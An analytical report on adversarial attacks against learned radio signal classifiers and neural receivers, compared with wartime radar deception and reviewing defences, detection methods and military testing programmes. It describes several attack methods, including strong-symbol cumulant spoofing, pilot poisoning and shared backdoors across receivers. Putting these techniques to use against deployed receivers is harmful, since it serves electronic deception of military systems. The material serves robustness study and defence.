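The normalized fourth-order cumulant C is −2 for BPSK and −1 for QPSK, so a simple classifier might put the boundary at −1.5. Gaussian noise increases the measured power P in the denominator but adds nothing to the numerator, so it moves C towards zero. If the classifier does not correct for noise, it classifies BPSK as QPSK once the noise exceeds about −8 dB relative to the signal.

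A sender can also change C with less power by making a few symbols very strong, because these have a large effect on the average of |x|⁴. If a BPSK sender transmits one symbol in 400 at four times the normal amplitude, C rises from −2 to about −1.48, and the classifier labels the signal QPSK. The added signal has a PSR of about −16.5 dB, roughly 8 dB less than the attack would need if it added noise instead. It causes no bit errors, because the strong symbols have the correct phase. The method works only if the sender's amplifier can briefly produce sixteen times the normal power and the listener records at least several hundred symbols. A listening post could easily defeat it by limiting the strength of each sample before computing C.

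So a designed classifier can also have weaknesses that take much less power to exploit than noise jamming does, and an attacker may find them without a copy of the receiver. A neural network differs in that nobody can read its weaknesses from its design. Its makers choose the layers, the data and the training method, and training then sets the weights. The makers can find weaknesses one at a time by computing a perturbation for any particular signal, but they cannot test every possible signal. With just two possible values for each of 256 inputs, there are about 10⁷⁷ signals.

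A direct comparison would run a neural network, a feature-based classifier and a likelihood test on the same perturbed signals. The studies discussed so far make only parts of this comparison, and they disagree about how robust hand-designed features are to such perturbations.

A perturbation with a PSR of −20 dB, spread evenly and unrelated to the symbols, changes the cumulant C for BPSK from −2 to about −1.96, which is far from the boundary. Maroto and colleagues' attacks at that power cut one network's accuracy almost to the level of guessing. The strong-symbol trick fools the cumulant classifier, but a likelihood test would still strongly favor BPSK over QPSK, because there is no signal on the Q axis. The trick's effect on a neural network can't be predicted without testing it.

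### Learned receivers that decode data

Engineers have also proposed neural networks for receivers that recover the message. In an autoencoder link, the transmitter and receiver are trained together and develop their own waveforms instead of using standard modulations such as BPSK or 16-QAM. Neural receivers proposed for 6G usually keep the standard modulations. Their networks replace the stages that estimate the effects of the path and turn samples into likely bits, and a conventional error-correcting code handles the remaining errors.

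Like jamming, an attack on such a receiver is meant to stop the enemy communicating. Its effect is also easier to notice than a wrong modulation label, because digital links normally include a check that reveals corrupted data. If the receiver asks for a repeat, the attacker can tell that the attack is working.

For a conventional link, an engineer can calculate how much power the attacker needs. If the sender uses BPSK with the seven-bit Hamming code, any two valid blocks differ in at least three symbols. The best possible decoder chooses the valid block closest to the received signal. To make it choose wrongly, the attacker has to push three symbols slightly more than halfway to their opposite values. That takes three units of energy against the signal's seven, a PSR of about −3.7 dB. Without noise, no weaker signal of any shape can cause an error. A fixed pattern at that power, sent without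 knowledge of the message, would succeed only on the one message in eight whose three symbols all have the right values for it.

Such a calculation is harder for a learned receiver, because training determines where the boundaries between messages lie. In 2019, Sadeghi and Larsson attacked an autoencoder that also sent four bits in seven symbols. Computed perturbations did more damage than jamming, and conventional coding withstood both better than the autoencoder did. The transfer results in *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning* (2026) suggest that newer designs still have the problem. But these links are small enough for an attacker to explore thoroughly, so the results may not carry over to a 6G receiver that uses standard modulations and a long error-correcting code, which could correct many of the errors a perturbation causes.

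Some learned receivers keep training while in use, adjusting their weights with pilots, symbols that both ends know in advance. Conventional receivers also use pilots, to measure the radio path, and jammers can exploit this. If one symbol in 14 is a pilot, a jammer that transmits only during pilots uses a fourteenth of the energy of continuous jamming but can spoil reception of the whole block.

*Transfer-based Adversarial Poisoning Attacks* (2024) applied the same idea to receivers that train on pilots. In simulation, an attacker with no knowledge of the target perturbed the pilots and impaired the receiver's ability to adapt to changing conditions. A conventional receiver usually recovers when it gets clean pilots, because it makes a new estimate from them. A learned receiver starts each update from its previous weights, so the damage may last longer. Clancy and Goergen's 2008 warning thus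 extends to the decoder.

### One weakness in many receivers

Armed forces have long risked having all equipment of one type fail at once. The Würzburg radars worked on similar frequencies, so in 1943 foil strips of about the same length affected every set within range of the bombers. Any two radars with the same tracking circuit share its weakness. But a commander can usually see this risk from the equipment list and can reduce it by buying radars of different designs.

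Receivers of different designs that use learned classifiers may share a weakness if they were trained on the same data. Salmi and Bogucka's trigger worked on three kinds of network because all three had learned from the same corrupted examples. Similarly, several suppliers might adapt one large pretrained network to their own receivers, and a backdoor or natural weakness in it could survive in all of them. An equipment list would show different suppliers and hardware but not the shared network.

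Even without a backdoor, networks trained on the same data tend to fail on the same perturbations, though less often the more their designs differ. Suppose a sender can fool each of ten listening posts half the time. If their errors are independent, it fools all ten about once in a thousand transmissions. If the posts share one model and receive exactly the same signal, it fools all ten half the time. Comparing the posts' reports would then not reveal the error, because all ten would give the same false label.

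In practice, the posts will not receive the same signal. Kim and colleagues found that when a separate transmitter sends the perturbation, differences between the paths can remove its effect. The posts are more likely to fail together when the sender adds the perturbation to its own signal, because the path then rotates both together, although noise and timing still vary from post to post. A trigger designed to survive fading is even more dangerous.

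Learning receivers can also pass errors to one another. The 2013 survey describes Clancy and Goergen's idea of a cognitive radio virus, in which a state in one radio causes behaviour that induces the same state in the next. For example, if radios avoid a channel because their neighbours avoid it, an attacker who drives one radio away may clear the channel over a wide area. Listening posts transmit nothing, so they cannot infect each other this way. But if they send their recordings to a common training set, a false signal that reached one post would affect the classifiers of all the others after the next update.

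## Recovering after a receiver has been deceived

When a false signal misleads a listening post, or several posts that share a training set, the owner has to discover the error, stop relying on the faulty equipment and repair or replace it. Radar crews and designers have faced the same task since the Second World War, and armed forces have a standing procedure for it.

### Protection built into the radar

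A radar crew can change the signal that a jammer has to imitate. A frequency-agile radar changes frequency from pulse to pulse, and a noise jammer that cannot follow has to cover every frequency the radar might use. If there are 20, each receives a twentieth of the jammer's power, a loss of 13 dB. Frequency agility also prevents a jammer from predicting the next pulse, so a leading-edge tracker can stay on the true echo.

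Designers also compare measurements that a jammer would have to falsify consistently, such as the change in an echo's delay and its Doppler shift. A similar check uses two antennas. A radar's main antenna picks up strong signals from the side, and the receiver treats them as if they came from straight ahead, so designers add a small antenna that is equally sensitive in all directions. If the main antenna is 30 dB more sensitive than the small one straight ahead and 10 dB less sensitive to the side, an echo from ahead is stronger in the main antenna, while a jammer to the side is stronger in the small one. The receiver can therefore discard the jammer's signal however powerful it is.

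A listening post can use only part of this. It cannot make the sender of a BPSK burst change frequency, and the sender has shaped every sample the post could compare. But the post's owner can change the network or how the signal is sampled without the sender knowing.

### The reprogramming cycle

When built-in protection fails, forces change the equipment or the way they use it. In their 2012 manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff divide these changes into tactics, software and hardware. Tactical changes include new equipment settings and mission data, while software changes include updates to threat libraries and the routines that sort signals.

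Suppose that a missile radar has always sent pulses 900 microseconds apart and starts sending them 1,300 microseconds apart, so that aircraft warning receivers no longer recognise it. The response has four phases:

1. Determine the threat. Analysts compare new recordings with what friendly equipment expects and flag anything incompatible. They then rule out errors by the collecting equipment and decide whether the radar has a new capability or is probably malfunctioning. The Joint Chiefs consider this validation the most important step of the phase.
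2. Determine the response. Analysts work out how the change affects friendly equipment and send commanders a system impact message, often with a recommendation. The service that uses the equipment decides what to do.
3. Create the change. Commanders usually consider new tactics first, such as avoiding the radar, because software and hardware take time. Engineers test any change in simulation, on the bench or on a range.
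4. Implement the change. Crews learn the new tactics in briefings before missions, and technicians install the new software or hardware.

Programmers also tailor equipment to a region by deleting from its memory the radars not found there, which speeds up processing and makes displays less ambiguous. The owner of a modulation classifier could similarly ignore labels for modulations that nobody in the area uses, which would leave an attacker fewer wrong labels to aim for.

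The recovery cycle begins when a recording conflicts with an expectation. For example, a radar's recorded pulse interval of 1,300 microseconds matches none of its library entries, so somebody investigates. When a listening post logs a perturbed BPSK burst as QPSK, the entry doesn't stand out because the log already contains many QPSK bursts.

### How Germany answered chaff

Over Hamburg in July 1943, clouds of metal strips filled German radar screens with false echoes. The operators could not pick out the bombers, but they knew at once that something was wrong. On the first night, Britain lost 12 of 791 bombers, about 1.5%, far fewer than usual.

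The Luftwaffe changed its tactics first. It expanded a scheme, begun earlier that month, in which pilots of single-engined fighters flew over the target city and looked for bombers against the fires and searchlights. Ground controllers also broadcast a running commentary that guided night fighters into the bomber stream. The chaff even helped them, because it showed roughly where the stream was.

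Engineers then modified existing radars. The Würzlaus attachment for the Würzburg radar separated aircraft from chaff by speed. At 560 MHz, a bomber approaching at 100 m per second raises the frequency of its echo by about 370 Hz, while chaff drifting toward the radar at 10 m per second raises it by about 37 Hz. The method worked less well in strong winds or against a bomber flying across the beam, because the frequency of that bomber's echo shifts little.

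The third answer was a new radar, which night fighters began to carry in the autumn of 1943. It worked near 90 MHz, a wavelength of about 3.3 m, so strips 27 cm long hardly affected it. In March 1944 Britain lost 95 of the 795 bombers it sent to Nuremberg, about 12%, although a bright moon also helped the fighters.

Britain learned the new radar's frequency only in July 1944, some nine months after the radar entered service, when a German night fighter landed in England because of its crew's navigational error. Britain could make longer strips within weeks, so most of the delay came from not knowing that it needed them.

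### RAND's lesson about speed

Zhang and colleagues at RAND draw on this period for their advice on military AI. They write that the contest between radars and jammers rewarded quickly recognising that the enemy had defeated a capability, withdrawing it and issuing a replacement. In their version of this cycle for AI, developing a patch or new tactics takes days to weeks, updating software takes hours and training personnel takes weeks. They give no typical time for noticing the attack. They say this "depends on luck", on how often people make spot checks and on statistical alerts.

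They add that software patches can provide most countermeasures, and that protecting a model against a known attack is often trivial. Their evidence comes from radar images of vehicles. Small metal reflectors, simulated at the centre of each vehicle, cut a detector's mean average precision from 57% to 32%. This score rewards both finding a vehicle and naming it correctly. After the researchers retrained the detector on images with reflectors, it scored 56%.

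This shows that retraining can work against a fixed disturbance that the owner can reproduce. The attacker in the test did not adapt to the retraining, and Zhang and colleagues left to later research what happens when attacker and defender keep adapting to each other. The reflectors were also easy to spot because they appear as bright points in the image.

Replacing a model is not always quick either. RAND's spare models, each trained on a third of the data, were only 10 to 12% accurate when the attacker knew nothing about them, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data. In University of Arizona experiments on signal classifiers, retraining the same design from new random weights helped only a little.

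### Noticing the error

Spot checks are slow to find rare perturbed bursts. Suppose a listening post logs 1,000 bursts a day, one of which carries a perturbation, and analysts recheck ten at random. They will recheck a perturbed burst about once every 100 days. If the classifier also mislabels one ordinary burst in ten, they will have seen about 100 ordinary errors by then and will have no particular reason to suspect that this one was deliberate.

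Statistical tests could speed this up. *Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning* (Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller, 2019) tried two on signals in four modulations, perturbed with the one-step sign method. One uses the ratio of a signal's peak power to its average power. Each modulation has a characteristic range for this ratio, and the ratio should survive transmission over a simple path because the path weakens strong and weak samples equally. The other uses the network's output. A trained network normally gives nearly all the probability to one label, but it spread the probability over several labels when given the perturbed signals.

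Both tests compare a set of suspect signals with a set of normal ones and calculate a p-value, the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two sets came from the same source. With 50 signals in each set, the power test gave p-values of 0.0004 or less for BPSK, QPSK and 8PSK, but 0.24 for 16-QAM, which is too high to be evidence of an attack. With 200 signals, the value for 16-QAM fell to 0.014. The output test gave values below 0.00001 for all four modulations with 50 signals.

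The power test also produced a false alarm. When the researchers compared two sets of 50 unperturbed BPSK signals, the p-value was 0.0044, low enough for most analysts to conclude that the sets differed. A more serious problem is that every suspect set contained only perturbed signals. The post in the example would need seven weeks to collect 50 perturbed bursts, and they would be scattered among thousands of genuine ones.

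Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller did not test a sender who knows about the checks. Such a sender could limit the change in peak power, or push the signal far enough past the decision boundary that the network gives the wrong label confidently. A perturbation that has to survive noise on the way to the receiver needs some of that extra distance anyway.

A detector that judges signals one at a time suits the listening post better. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification*, trained a network to separate perturbed signals from clean ones. It recognised about 97% of clean signals as clean and caught nearly all perturbations from a repeated-step gradient attack at medium and high power. It did worse against an attack that searches for the smallest change that will fool the classifier. At the listening post, a 3%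 false-alarm rate means about 30 false alarms a day for one perturbed burst, so analysts would have about 31 bursts to recheck instead of 1,000. That reduction depends on the enemy using an attack similar to those in the detector's training.

RAND's experiment with recorded voices also suggests that computed perturbations are harder to notice than crude interference. When the researchers plotted statistical features of the recordings, the recordings with added static, reduced volume or a lower sampling rate formed separate groups, but the ones with computed perturbations were much harder to tell from the originals.

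### Retraining on perturbed signals

Once the owner knows about the attack, the usual repair is adversarial training. Maroto and colleagues write it as a problem with two opposing parts:

minimise over θ: (1/N) Σᵢ max L(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

Here θ denotes the network's weights, xᵢ a training signal with correct label yᵢ, and L the loss. The maximum is over all perturbations δᵢ whose largest value is within a set limit. In practice, training computes a perturbation for each signal against the current network, adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed signal, and repeats this many times.

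Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller reported that adversarial training on their four modulations raised accuracy on perturbed signals from 48% to 77%, while accuracy on clean signals stayed above 99%. They used only the one-step attack. In 2022 Maroto and colleagues published a harder test at EUSIPCO, a European signal-processing conference. It used the 24-modulation dataset and twenty-step attack described earlier, and the attacker computed new perturbations on the retrained network. The table gives accuracy at several perturbation-to-signal ratios (PSRs).

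| Network | Training | Clean | −25 dB | −20 dB | −15 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VT-CNN2 | Ordinary | 45.2% | 9.9% | 5.1% | 2.0% |
| VT-CNN2 | Perturbed at −20 dB | 37.2% | 29.2% | 25.1% | 13.7% |
| ResNet | Ordinary | 60.8% | 24.6% | 17.7% | 10.6% |
| ResNet | Perturbed at −20 dB | 36.1% | 34.2% | 32.5% | 28.6% |

The defence still works against an attacker who adapts, but retraining lowered the ResNet's accuracy by 25 points on clean signals and raised it by 15 points on signals perturbed at −20 dB. The retrained network would therefore make fewer errors overall only if more than about 60% of all signals carried such perturbations. For VT-CNN2 the share is about 30%. A listening post that receives mostly ordinary traffic would do better with the original network, unless the few perturbed signals matter much more than the rest.

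Noise further reduces the gain from retraining. When the researchers applied the perturbation and then added noise 20 dB below the signal, the ordinary ResNet was 34.1% accurate at a PSR of −25 dB and the retrained one was 34.0% accurate.

Adversarial training can leave a network very vulnerable to attacks it was not trained on. In *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, a network trained on one gradient attack was only 30% accurate against DeepFool.

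The owner can do this kind of training without recordings of the enemy's attack, by computing perturbations on its own network, but some other repairs require recordings. Dong and colleagues estimate Shapley values to find which of a signal's 128 samples do the most harm, then delete those samples and retrain the network on the shortened signals. A sample's Shapley value measures how much it adds to the score for the correct label, averaged over every possible combination of the other samples. At the highest attack strength, the method raised accuracy by between 25 and 51 points under three gradient attacks. However, it requires signals with known labels that have undergone the same attack as the unknown ones. A cooperating sender can provide these by transmitting known signals through the disturbed channel. A listening post can't get them this way when the enemy adds the perturbation to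 its own transmission, so its analysts would have to find and label perturbed bursts by hand.

Dong and colleagues also computed the perturbations on the original network, so their attacker did not respond to the repair. In the field, an attacker may be slow to respond. German crews saw at once that chaff had defeated their radars, and the British soon learned from their losses that Germany was recovering. But a sender that perturbs its bursts cannot see how the classifier labels them, so it will not know that the post's owner has patched the classifier. The patch may last longer than a fix to a radar would because, like the original deception, it can go unnoticed.

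### Shifted views, denoising and quantisation

Other defences try to weaken the perturbation before or during classification. Flowers and colleagues found that small shifts in time or frequency weakened their perturbations, so they proposed classifying several slightly shifted copies of each signal. If the copies receive different labels, the receiver can flag the signal or use the most common label.

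They did not test this defence, and an attacker could prepare for it by computing a perturbation that works on average over many offsets. The universal perturbations that Sadeghi and Larsson tested lost little of their effect when shifted in time, so comparing delayed copies would probably not expose them. RAND's researchers proposed a similar defence for aerial images, in which separate models examine each image at several scales. They also tried a stronger measure, shuffling an image's pixels in a way the attacker cannot easily copy, which made attacks much less effective but cut the model's accuracy by 20%.

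The JiT-based method, from 2026, passes each signal through a second network that removes the perturbation. The researchers train this denoiser on mixtures of a clean signal x and random noise ε,

x<sub>t</sub> = t x + (1 − t) ε

and the network learns to recover x. At t = 1 the mixture is a clean signal and at t = 0 it is pure noise. In use, the denoiser treats every received signal as a mixture with a fixed t, and the classifier labels the result. A low t removes more of the perturbation but also more of the signal. On signals with an SNR of 10 dB, accuracy without an attack was 80% at t = 0.9, 70% at t = 0.85 and 38% at t = 0.7.

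The researchers chose 0.85 and compared the denoiser with adversarial training. Under a repeated-step gradient attack, the denoiser kept accuracy between 42% and 37% as the limit on the change to each input value rose from 0.1 to 0.2. For a signal with an average power of 1, these limits correspond to PSRs of at most −17 and −11 dB. The denoiser beat adversarial training by at least a fifth in relative terms against this attack and did about twice as well against the strongest DeepFool attack. It also trained in about a twelfth of the time.

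The paper describes no attack computed through the denoiser and the classifier together, and its results look like those of an attacker who did not know about the denoiser. AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, should do at least as much damage as a single gradient attack, but it left accuracy higher, at 47% for the weakest setting. The most damaging attack, which was designed to transfer between models, cut accuracy to between 35% and 23%.

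Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic (2026), in *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers*, compress the signal into a short code. An encoder turns 1,024 IQ samples into 64 segments and replaces each with one of 128 stored patterns. A small perturbation should usually leave the choice of pattern unchanged. The code takes 448 bits, about 1/146 of the original data.

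One design builds the code into a classifier for six kinds of signal, including BPSK-like amplitude modulation, frequency-shift keying and OFDM. Accuracy on clean signals fell from 100% to 99.5%. Under a repeated-step attack with a limit of 0.1, the new classifier was about 90% accurate and the ordinary one about 33%. In a second design, the code is part of a separate filter that rebuilds the signal before an ordinary classifier labels it, and accuracy stayed above 95% at small and medium attack strengths.

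The attacker knew the classifier with the built-in code, so this was a stricter test than attacking an undefended network. But this design chooses a pattern in an abrupt, partly random step, so the gradients that guide an attack may be misleading. A stronger test would average the gradient over many random choices. The paper describes no attack computed through the separate filter. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic also used only strong signals and added the perturbations digitally, so the result is weak evidence of how the defense would handle a noisy burst received by radio.

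Maroto and colleagues warned in 2022 that defences which filter the input or combine several networks may fail against an attacker who knows the whole system. It is still unclear whether these newer methods would withstand such an attacker.

### What a retrained network still gets wrong

Perturbations against Maroto and colleagues' retrained network pushed symbols towards the real BPSK points. A perturbation would have to do the same to mislead a maximum-likelihood classifier.

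The resemblance is partial. When the original signal was already BPSK, the perturbation reduced the spread of the symbols on the Q axis but not the I axis. The researchers think this is because the network relies mainly on the Q component, which is almost absent only in BPSK and one similar modulation in their dataset. They showed the effect in plots of two signals and did not measure it over the whole dataset.

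If a classifier became fully robust in this sense, an attacker would gain little from knowing its weights. The lowest-power way to disguise BPSK as QPSK would be to add a real Q component, which requires only textbook knowledge of modulation. Suppose the BPSK symbols lie at +1 and −1 and the added signal moves each symbol up or down by q. A maximum-likelihood classifier that corrects for overall power chooses QPSK when q exceeds √2 − 1, or about 0.41, which is a PSR of about −7.7 dB. The network that Flowers and colleagues attacked mislabelled a BPSK signal at about −15 dB, so full robustness could make the attacker use about 7 dB more perturbation power.

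The result would still differ from noise jamming and belong with the older forms of deception. The added signal carries false information, and every receiver that classifies signals by their constellation points would make the same error, as a radar does with a well-made false echo. Robustness also cannot protect modulations as close together as 16-QAM and 64-QAM, so Maroto and colleagues suggest a separate perturbation limit for each modulation.

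The retrained networks have not reached that point. VT-CNN2's accuracy still fell from 37% to 14% as the perturbation grew to −15 dB, though some of that loss must come from dense modulations that no classifier could have told apart. Running a maximum-likelihood classifier on the same perturbed signals would show how much.

A robust classifier would also make the attack easier to notice. At an SNR of 10 dB, the two clusters of a BPSK burst with a q of 0.41 each split visibly into two on a plot of the burst, so an analyst who rechecked it would see that something had been added.

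## What the comparison means for fielding learned classifiers

Armed forces want learned classifiers because they intercept more signals than their analysts can check, so nobody will recheck most of the labels in a listening post's log. Defences are therefore worth paying for, but only against attacks that an enemy would use. An enemy can also mislead the post with noise, decoys or an unfamiliar waveform, and will probably choose whichever method is cheapest and most reliable.

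### Computed static against ordinary static

Zhang and colleagues at RAND tested this choice in 2022, using voices instead of modulations. In their scenario, an American force searches for a hidden enemy asset with cameras, imaging radar and signals intelligence. The force relies on AI because people can examine only a small part of the sensor data. For signals intelligence, the study used speaker identification, in which a neural network matches a voice to a person on a list. Public voice recordings are plentiful, and using them kept the study unclassified.

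RAND researchers used recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers to compare a computed attack with three crude changes that any sender could make. The computed attack, which Carlini and Wagner published in 2018, adds static too faint for a listener to notice. When the researchers applied it to a recording of "we plan on retreating", a speech-recognition program transcribed the result as "continue forward".

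| Change to the recording | Speakers correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Computed attack | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Lowering the sampling rate by only 10% did serious damage, and Zhang and colleagues say a human ear does not notice the difference.

However, this comparison puts the computed attack at a disadvantage, because Carlini and Wagner designed it to fool transcription programs and RAND tried it on a network with a different task. Against a transcription program that the attacker could access directly, it succeeded every time, after about a minute of computing for each second of audio. The RAND experiment therefore shows that a perturbation borrowed from another task can do less harm than noise. In the white-box experiments on modulation classifiers, where the attacker computed the perturbation on the target itself,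 the perturbation did more harm than noise.

The researchers also sent recordings by radio, using a HackRF One software-defined transmitter. The received audio contained so much static that the transcription program failed on altered and unaltered recordings alike. Nobody would field a receiver that performed this badly, so the test provides little evidence of how a perturbation would affect the program over a link clear enough for transcription.

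The sampling-rate result suggests that our BPSK sender could try to fool a classifier by sending its symbols 10% more slowly than usual. A classifier trained on eight samples per symbol would then receive 8.8. Headquarters would only need to know the new rate, and the sender would need no extra power and no knowledge of the enemy's network. We can't tell from the voice experiment how well this would work against a modulation classifier. But RAND's proposed remedies, training the network on many rates or first converting every recording to one rate, would also apply here.

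### RAND's conclusion and the case against it

Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to American defence applications than academic research implies. Attackers need a lot of information, they often have no practical way to deliver the attack, and simpler methods may work better.

Much of their evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers with full knowledge of the object detectors tried to confuse them with patterns on a Jeep viewed from a drone. When the researchers added the patterns digitally, detection fell almost to zero. Printed patterns attached to the Jeep distracted the detectors at low altitude but stopped working once the drone climbed above about 100 feet, because the camera could no longer resolve them. At realistic distances, an enemy might need a pattern the size of a football field.

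In radio, unlike photography, distance does not change the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) when the sender perturbs its own signal, so RAND's most vivid objection does not apply.

Another of their arguments does apply to radio. If a pattern fooled the detector in 99% of video frames, and the errors were independent, a camera taking 30 frames per second would still identify the vehicle about every 3.3 seconds. A radio that sends 100 perturbed bursts a day and fools the classifier on 90% of them still leaves ten correct entries in the log.

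Zhang and colleagues at RAND also considered imaging radar, where an enemy can use digital radio frequency memory (DRFM) to add noise or false objects to the image. Such signals can fool people as well as software. The researchers saw no operational reason for an enemy to use a perturbation that fools only the software, although they noted that the DRFM method requires accurate tracking of the radar. Similarly, the sender of a BPSK burst can turn it into genuine QPSK.

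The researchers acknowledge that they tested only a few combinations of model and attack, and that success rates vary from one model to another. They could not reproduce some published attacks and suspected that other researchers had picked favourable examples. The field also advanced while they worked. FAKEBOB, a newer attack on speaker recognition, needs only the ability to query a model. It succeeded 34 to 68% of the time when transferred to other models and 70 to 100% of the time when played through the air. In such tests the loudspeaker usually stands next to the microphone in a quiet room. Zhang and colleagues still thought that attacks of this kind could be approaching operational relevance.

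The largest gap is deception by false positives, which the study left for later work. Suppose analysts can recheck 50 flagged bursts a day, and the classifier flags five that matter. If the enemy adds 200 worthless bursts that the classifier also flags, the chance that analysts check any particular one of the five falls to 50 in 205, or 24%, even though the enemy has hidden nothing. Zhang and colleagues point out that false alarms also give the defender examples for retraining, though analysts must first recognise them as false.

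A perturbation helps an enemy create such decoys only if it is easier to produce than the real waveform, and for most modulations it isn't. Any software-defined radio can send genuine 16-QAM, for example, so an enemy who wants to fill the log with 16-QAM has little use for a perturbation.

### What armies have actually done

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, says in the description of its counter-AI programme that attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" (*SABER*, still online in January 2026). The statement covers all kinds of military AI, including radio classifiers. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) adds that most demonstrations took place in laboratory conditions.

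The lack of public reports of computed perturbations in field use is weak evidence that they haven't been used. A sender whose perturbation worked would have good reason to keep it secret, and the operators of the listening post it fooled might never know. Still, nothing public supports treating computed perturbations as an established weapon, while there is plenty of evidence for the older methods.

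The evidence from Ukraine concerns jamming and decoys. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes how satellite-navigation jamming and communications blackouts shape combat there. Ryan and Singer (2025), in *The Future of Deception in War*, describe a December 2024 attack near the village of Lyptsi in which Ukrainian drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines that played recorded voices to suggest that soldiers were there. Dozens of uncrewed ground vehicles then attacked elsewhere and took a section of trench.

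The loudspeakers worked on anyone who heard them, and no one had to know how a receiver's software was built. Ryan and Singer also quote a principle of American doctrine that the enemy's surveillance system is normally a channel for the deception, and the target is a commander who must make a particular decision. A perturbation may succeed in mislabeling a burst, but that matters to a commander only if it changes where forces go or what they shoot at.

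Chinese military writers discuss attacks on models directly. According to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*, the People's Liberation Army (PLA) divides its targets into data, algorithms and computing power. A 2024 study by PLA researchers lists data pollution, backdoors and adversarial attacks among the methods of attack. Radar crews in 1943 would have recognized other Chinese methods, such as coatings that alter a vehicle's radar signature and emitters that imitate another vehicle.

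In Defense One's account of an exercise at Zhurihe in the Gobi Desert, older methods played the larger part in deceiving AI-assisted targeting. The force using it fired at decoy guns and at imitated unit signatures, revealing its own firing positions. The controllers then announced that the force had lost more than half of its fire units. China staged the exercise, so it is better evidence of what the PLA wants to practise than of how a foreign targeting system would perform.

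Chinese companies sell equipment for the same purpose. Chengdu M&S Electronics lists generators of false target signals and simulators that play back hostile radar and communications signals. JX Gauss advertises inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts. RealAI offers software that automatically builds test cases to fool a model. RealAI markets the software as a defence, but Defense One notes that people who use such tools also learn how to attack. These product listings are not evidence that the PLA has bought any of this equipment or software.

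Kunertova asked experts which hostile actions against military AI were most likely. They named blinding surveillance sensors, feeding algorithms confusing data, cutting undersea cables and spying on suppliers' laboratories, but not computed perturbations. She concludes that military AI creates no new kinds of vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks. She bases this on interviews and a workshop about military AI in general, where few participants are likely to have had modulation classifiers in mind. The experts may well be right about which attacks are likely, even if the claim about novelty is too broad.

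### Programmes that test military AI

DARPA's Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) programme aims to build an exemplary "red team", a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. Its targets are autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that the US could deploy within one to three years. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, the programme manager, Nathaniel Bastian, criticises earlier work for concentrating on the AI model. An enemy can also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors, the data links and the development process.

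He described a programme of about two years. It begins with four months of planning, followed by nine months of exercises against ground vehicles. The team then repeats the exercises with drones and writes up its methods.

Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems to develop physical, cyber, electronic-warfare and adversarial-AI techniques. SAM Daily's notice, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), dates the award to 1 February 2026. If the schedule runs from that date, the ground-vehicle exercises will last until about March 2027 and the drone exercises until late 2027.

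Part of the design of DARPA's SABER program would suit a test of modulation classifiers. The agency says in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) that it will give the red team different amounts of information about the system under test, to measure how much each level of access helps. This would extend RAND's graded-knowledge experiment beyond the laboratory. But the sensors one bidder listed for the test vehicles were cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and thermal imagers, so an army that fields learned signal classifiers can't assume SABER's results will apply to them.

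Defense One also names GARD, a DARPA effort on adversarial robustness, and TrojAI, an intelligence-community effort to detect backdoors, as foundations for American testing. Recent public work by allies looks more like analysis than trials. NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist was a partner in Kunertova's study, and the British Foreign Office commissioned RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (29 September 2026), which examines how attacks on military AI could affect relations between states in a crisis.

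### Sorting intercepts for an analyst

The harm from a wrong label depends on how the label is used. In a listening post that uses labels to decide which bursts analysts see first, a wrong label delays or hides intelligence. If the post has kept the recordings, staff can still recover that intelligence by running a corrected classifier on them.

In RAND's hypothetical operation, people review the system's positive detections but not the signals it rejects, so an enemy can stay hidden by getting its signals rejected. Analysts should therefore draw some of their spot checks from the rejected signals, choosing them by a property that the perturbation can't alter.

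Direction of arrival is a good candidate for choosing which bursts to recheck. In the earlier example, analysts rechecked ten of 1,000 bursts a day at random, so they rechecked the day's one perturbed burst about once every 100 days. Suppose 50 of the bursts, including the perturbed one, come from the sector that worries a commander. If analysts use all ten checks on that sector, they will recheck a perturbed burst about once every five days. The other sectors then go unchecked, so this only helps if the commander has picked the right one.

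Labels can be useful here even if an enemy sometimes defeats them. The post should use them to set the order in which analysts look at bursts, not to decide which bursts to delete.

### Choosing a jamming response

Kunertova expects signal-processing algorithms to suggest waveforms that counter hostile signals in real time. A jammer that picks its waveform from a classifier's label acts within moments, so an analyst has no time to correct a wrong label first.

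A wrong choice can be worse than no choice. Suppose the enemy's link uses BPSK with symbols at +1 and −1, and a jammer arrives with equal power and in perfect alignment. If the classifier correctly reports BPSK, the jammer sends random BPSK and a quarter of the bits come out wrong. If a perturbation makes the classifier report QPSK, the jammer may send QPSK, which puts half of its power on the Q axis, where the receiver ignores it. The other half moves each symbol by 0.71, short of the boundary at a distance of 1, and in the absence of other noise the receiver decodes every bit. Gaussian noise with the same total power, also split between I and Q, would spoil about 8% of them. (The 16% quoted earlier assumes that all of the noise falls on the I axis.)

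Real jammers rarely achieve such alignment, and without it a tailored waveform loses much of its advantage over noise. A sensible rule would be to use noise by default and a tailored waveform only when the classifier is confident and a second method agrees. The jammer would then lose a few decibels at worst, and a false label couldn't make it stop transmitting.

Automatic jamming also lets the enemy probe the classifier by watching how the jammer responds, which isn't possible with a silent listening post. Designers could delay some responses or choose some at random so that the enemy learns less, but this would further reduce the jamming's effectiveness.

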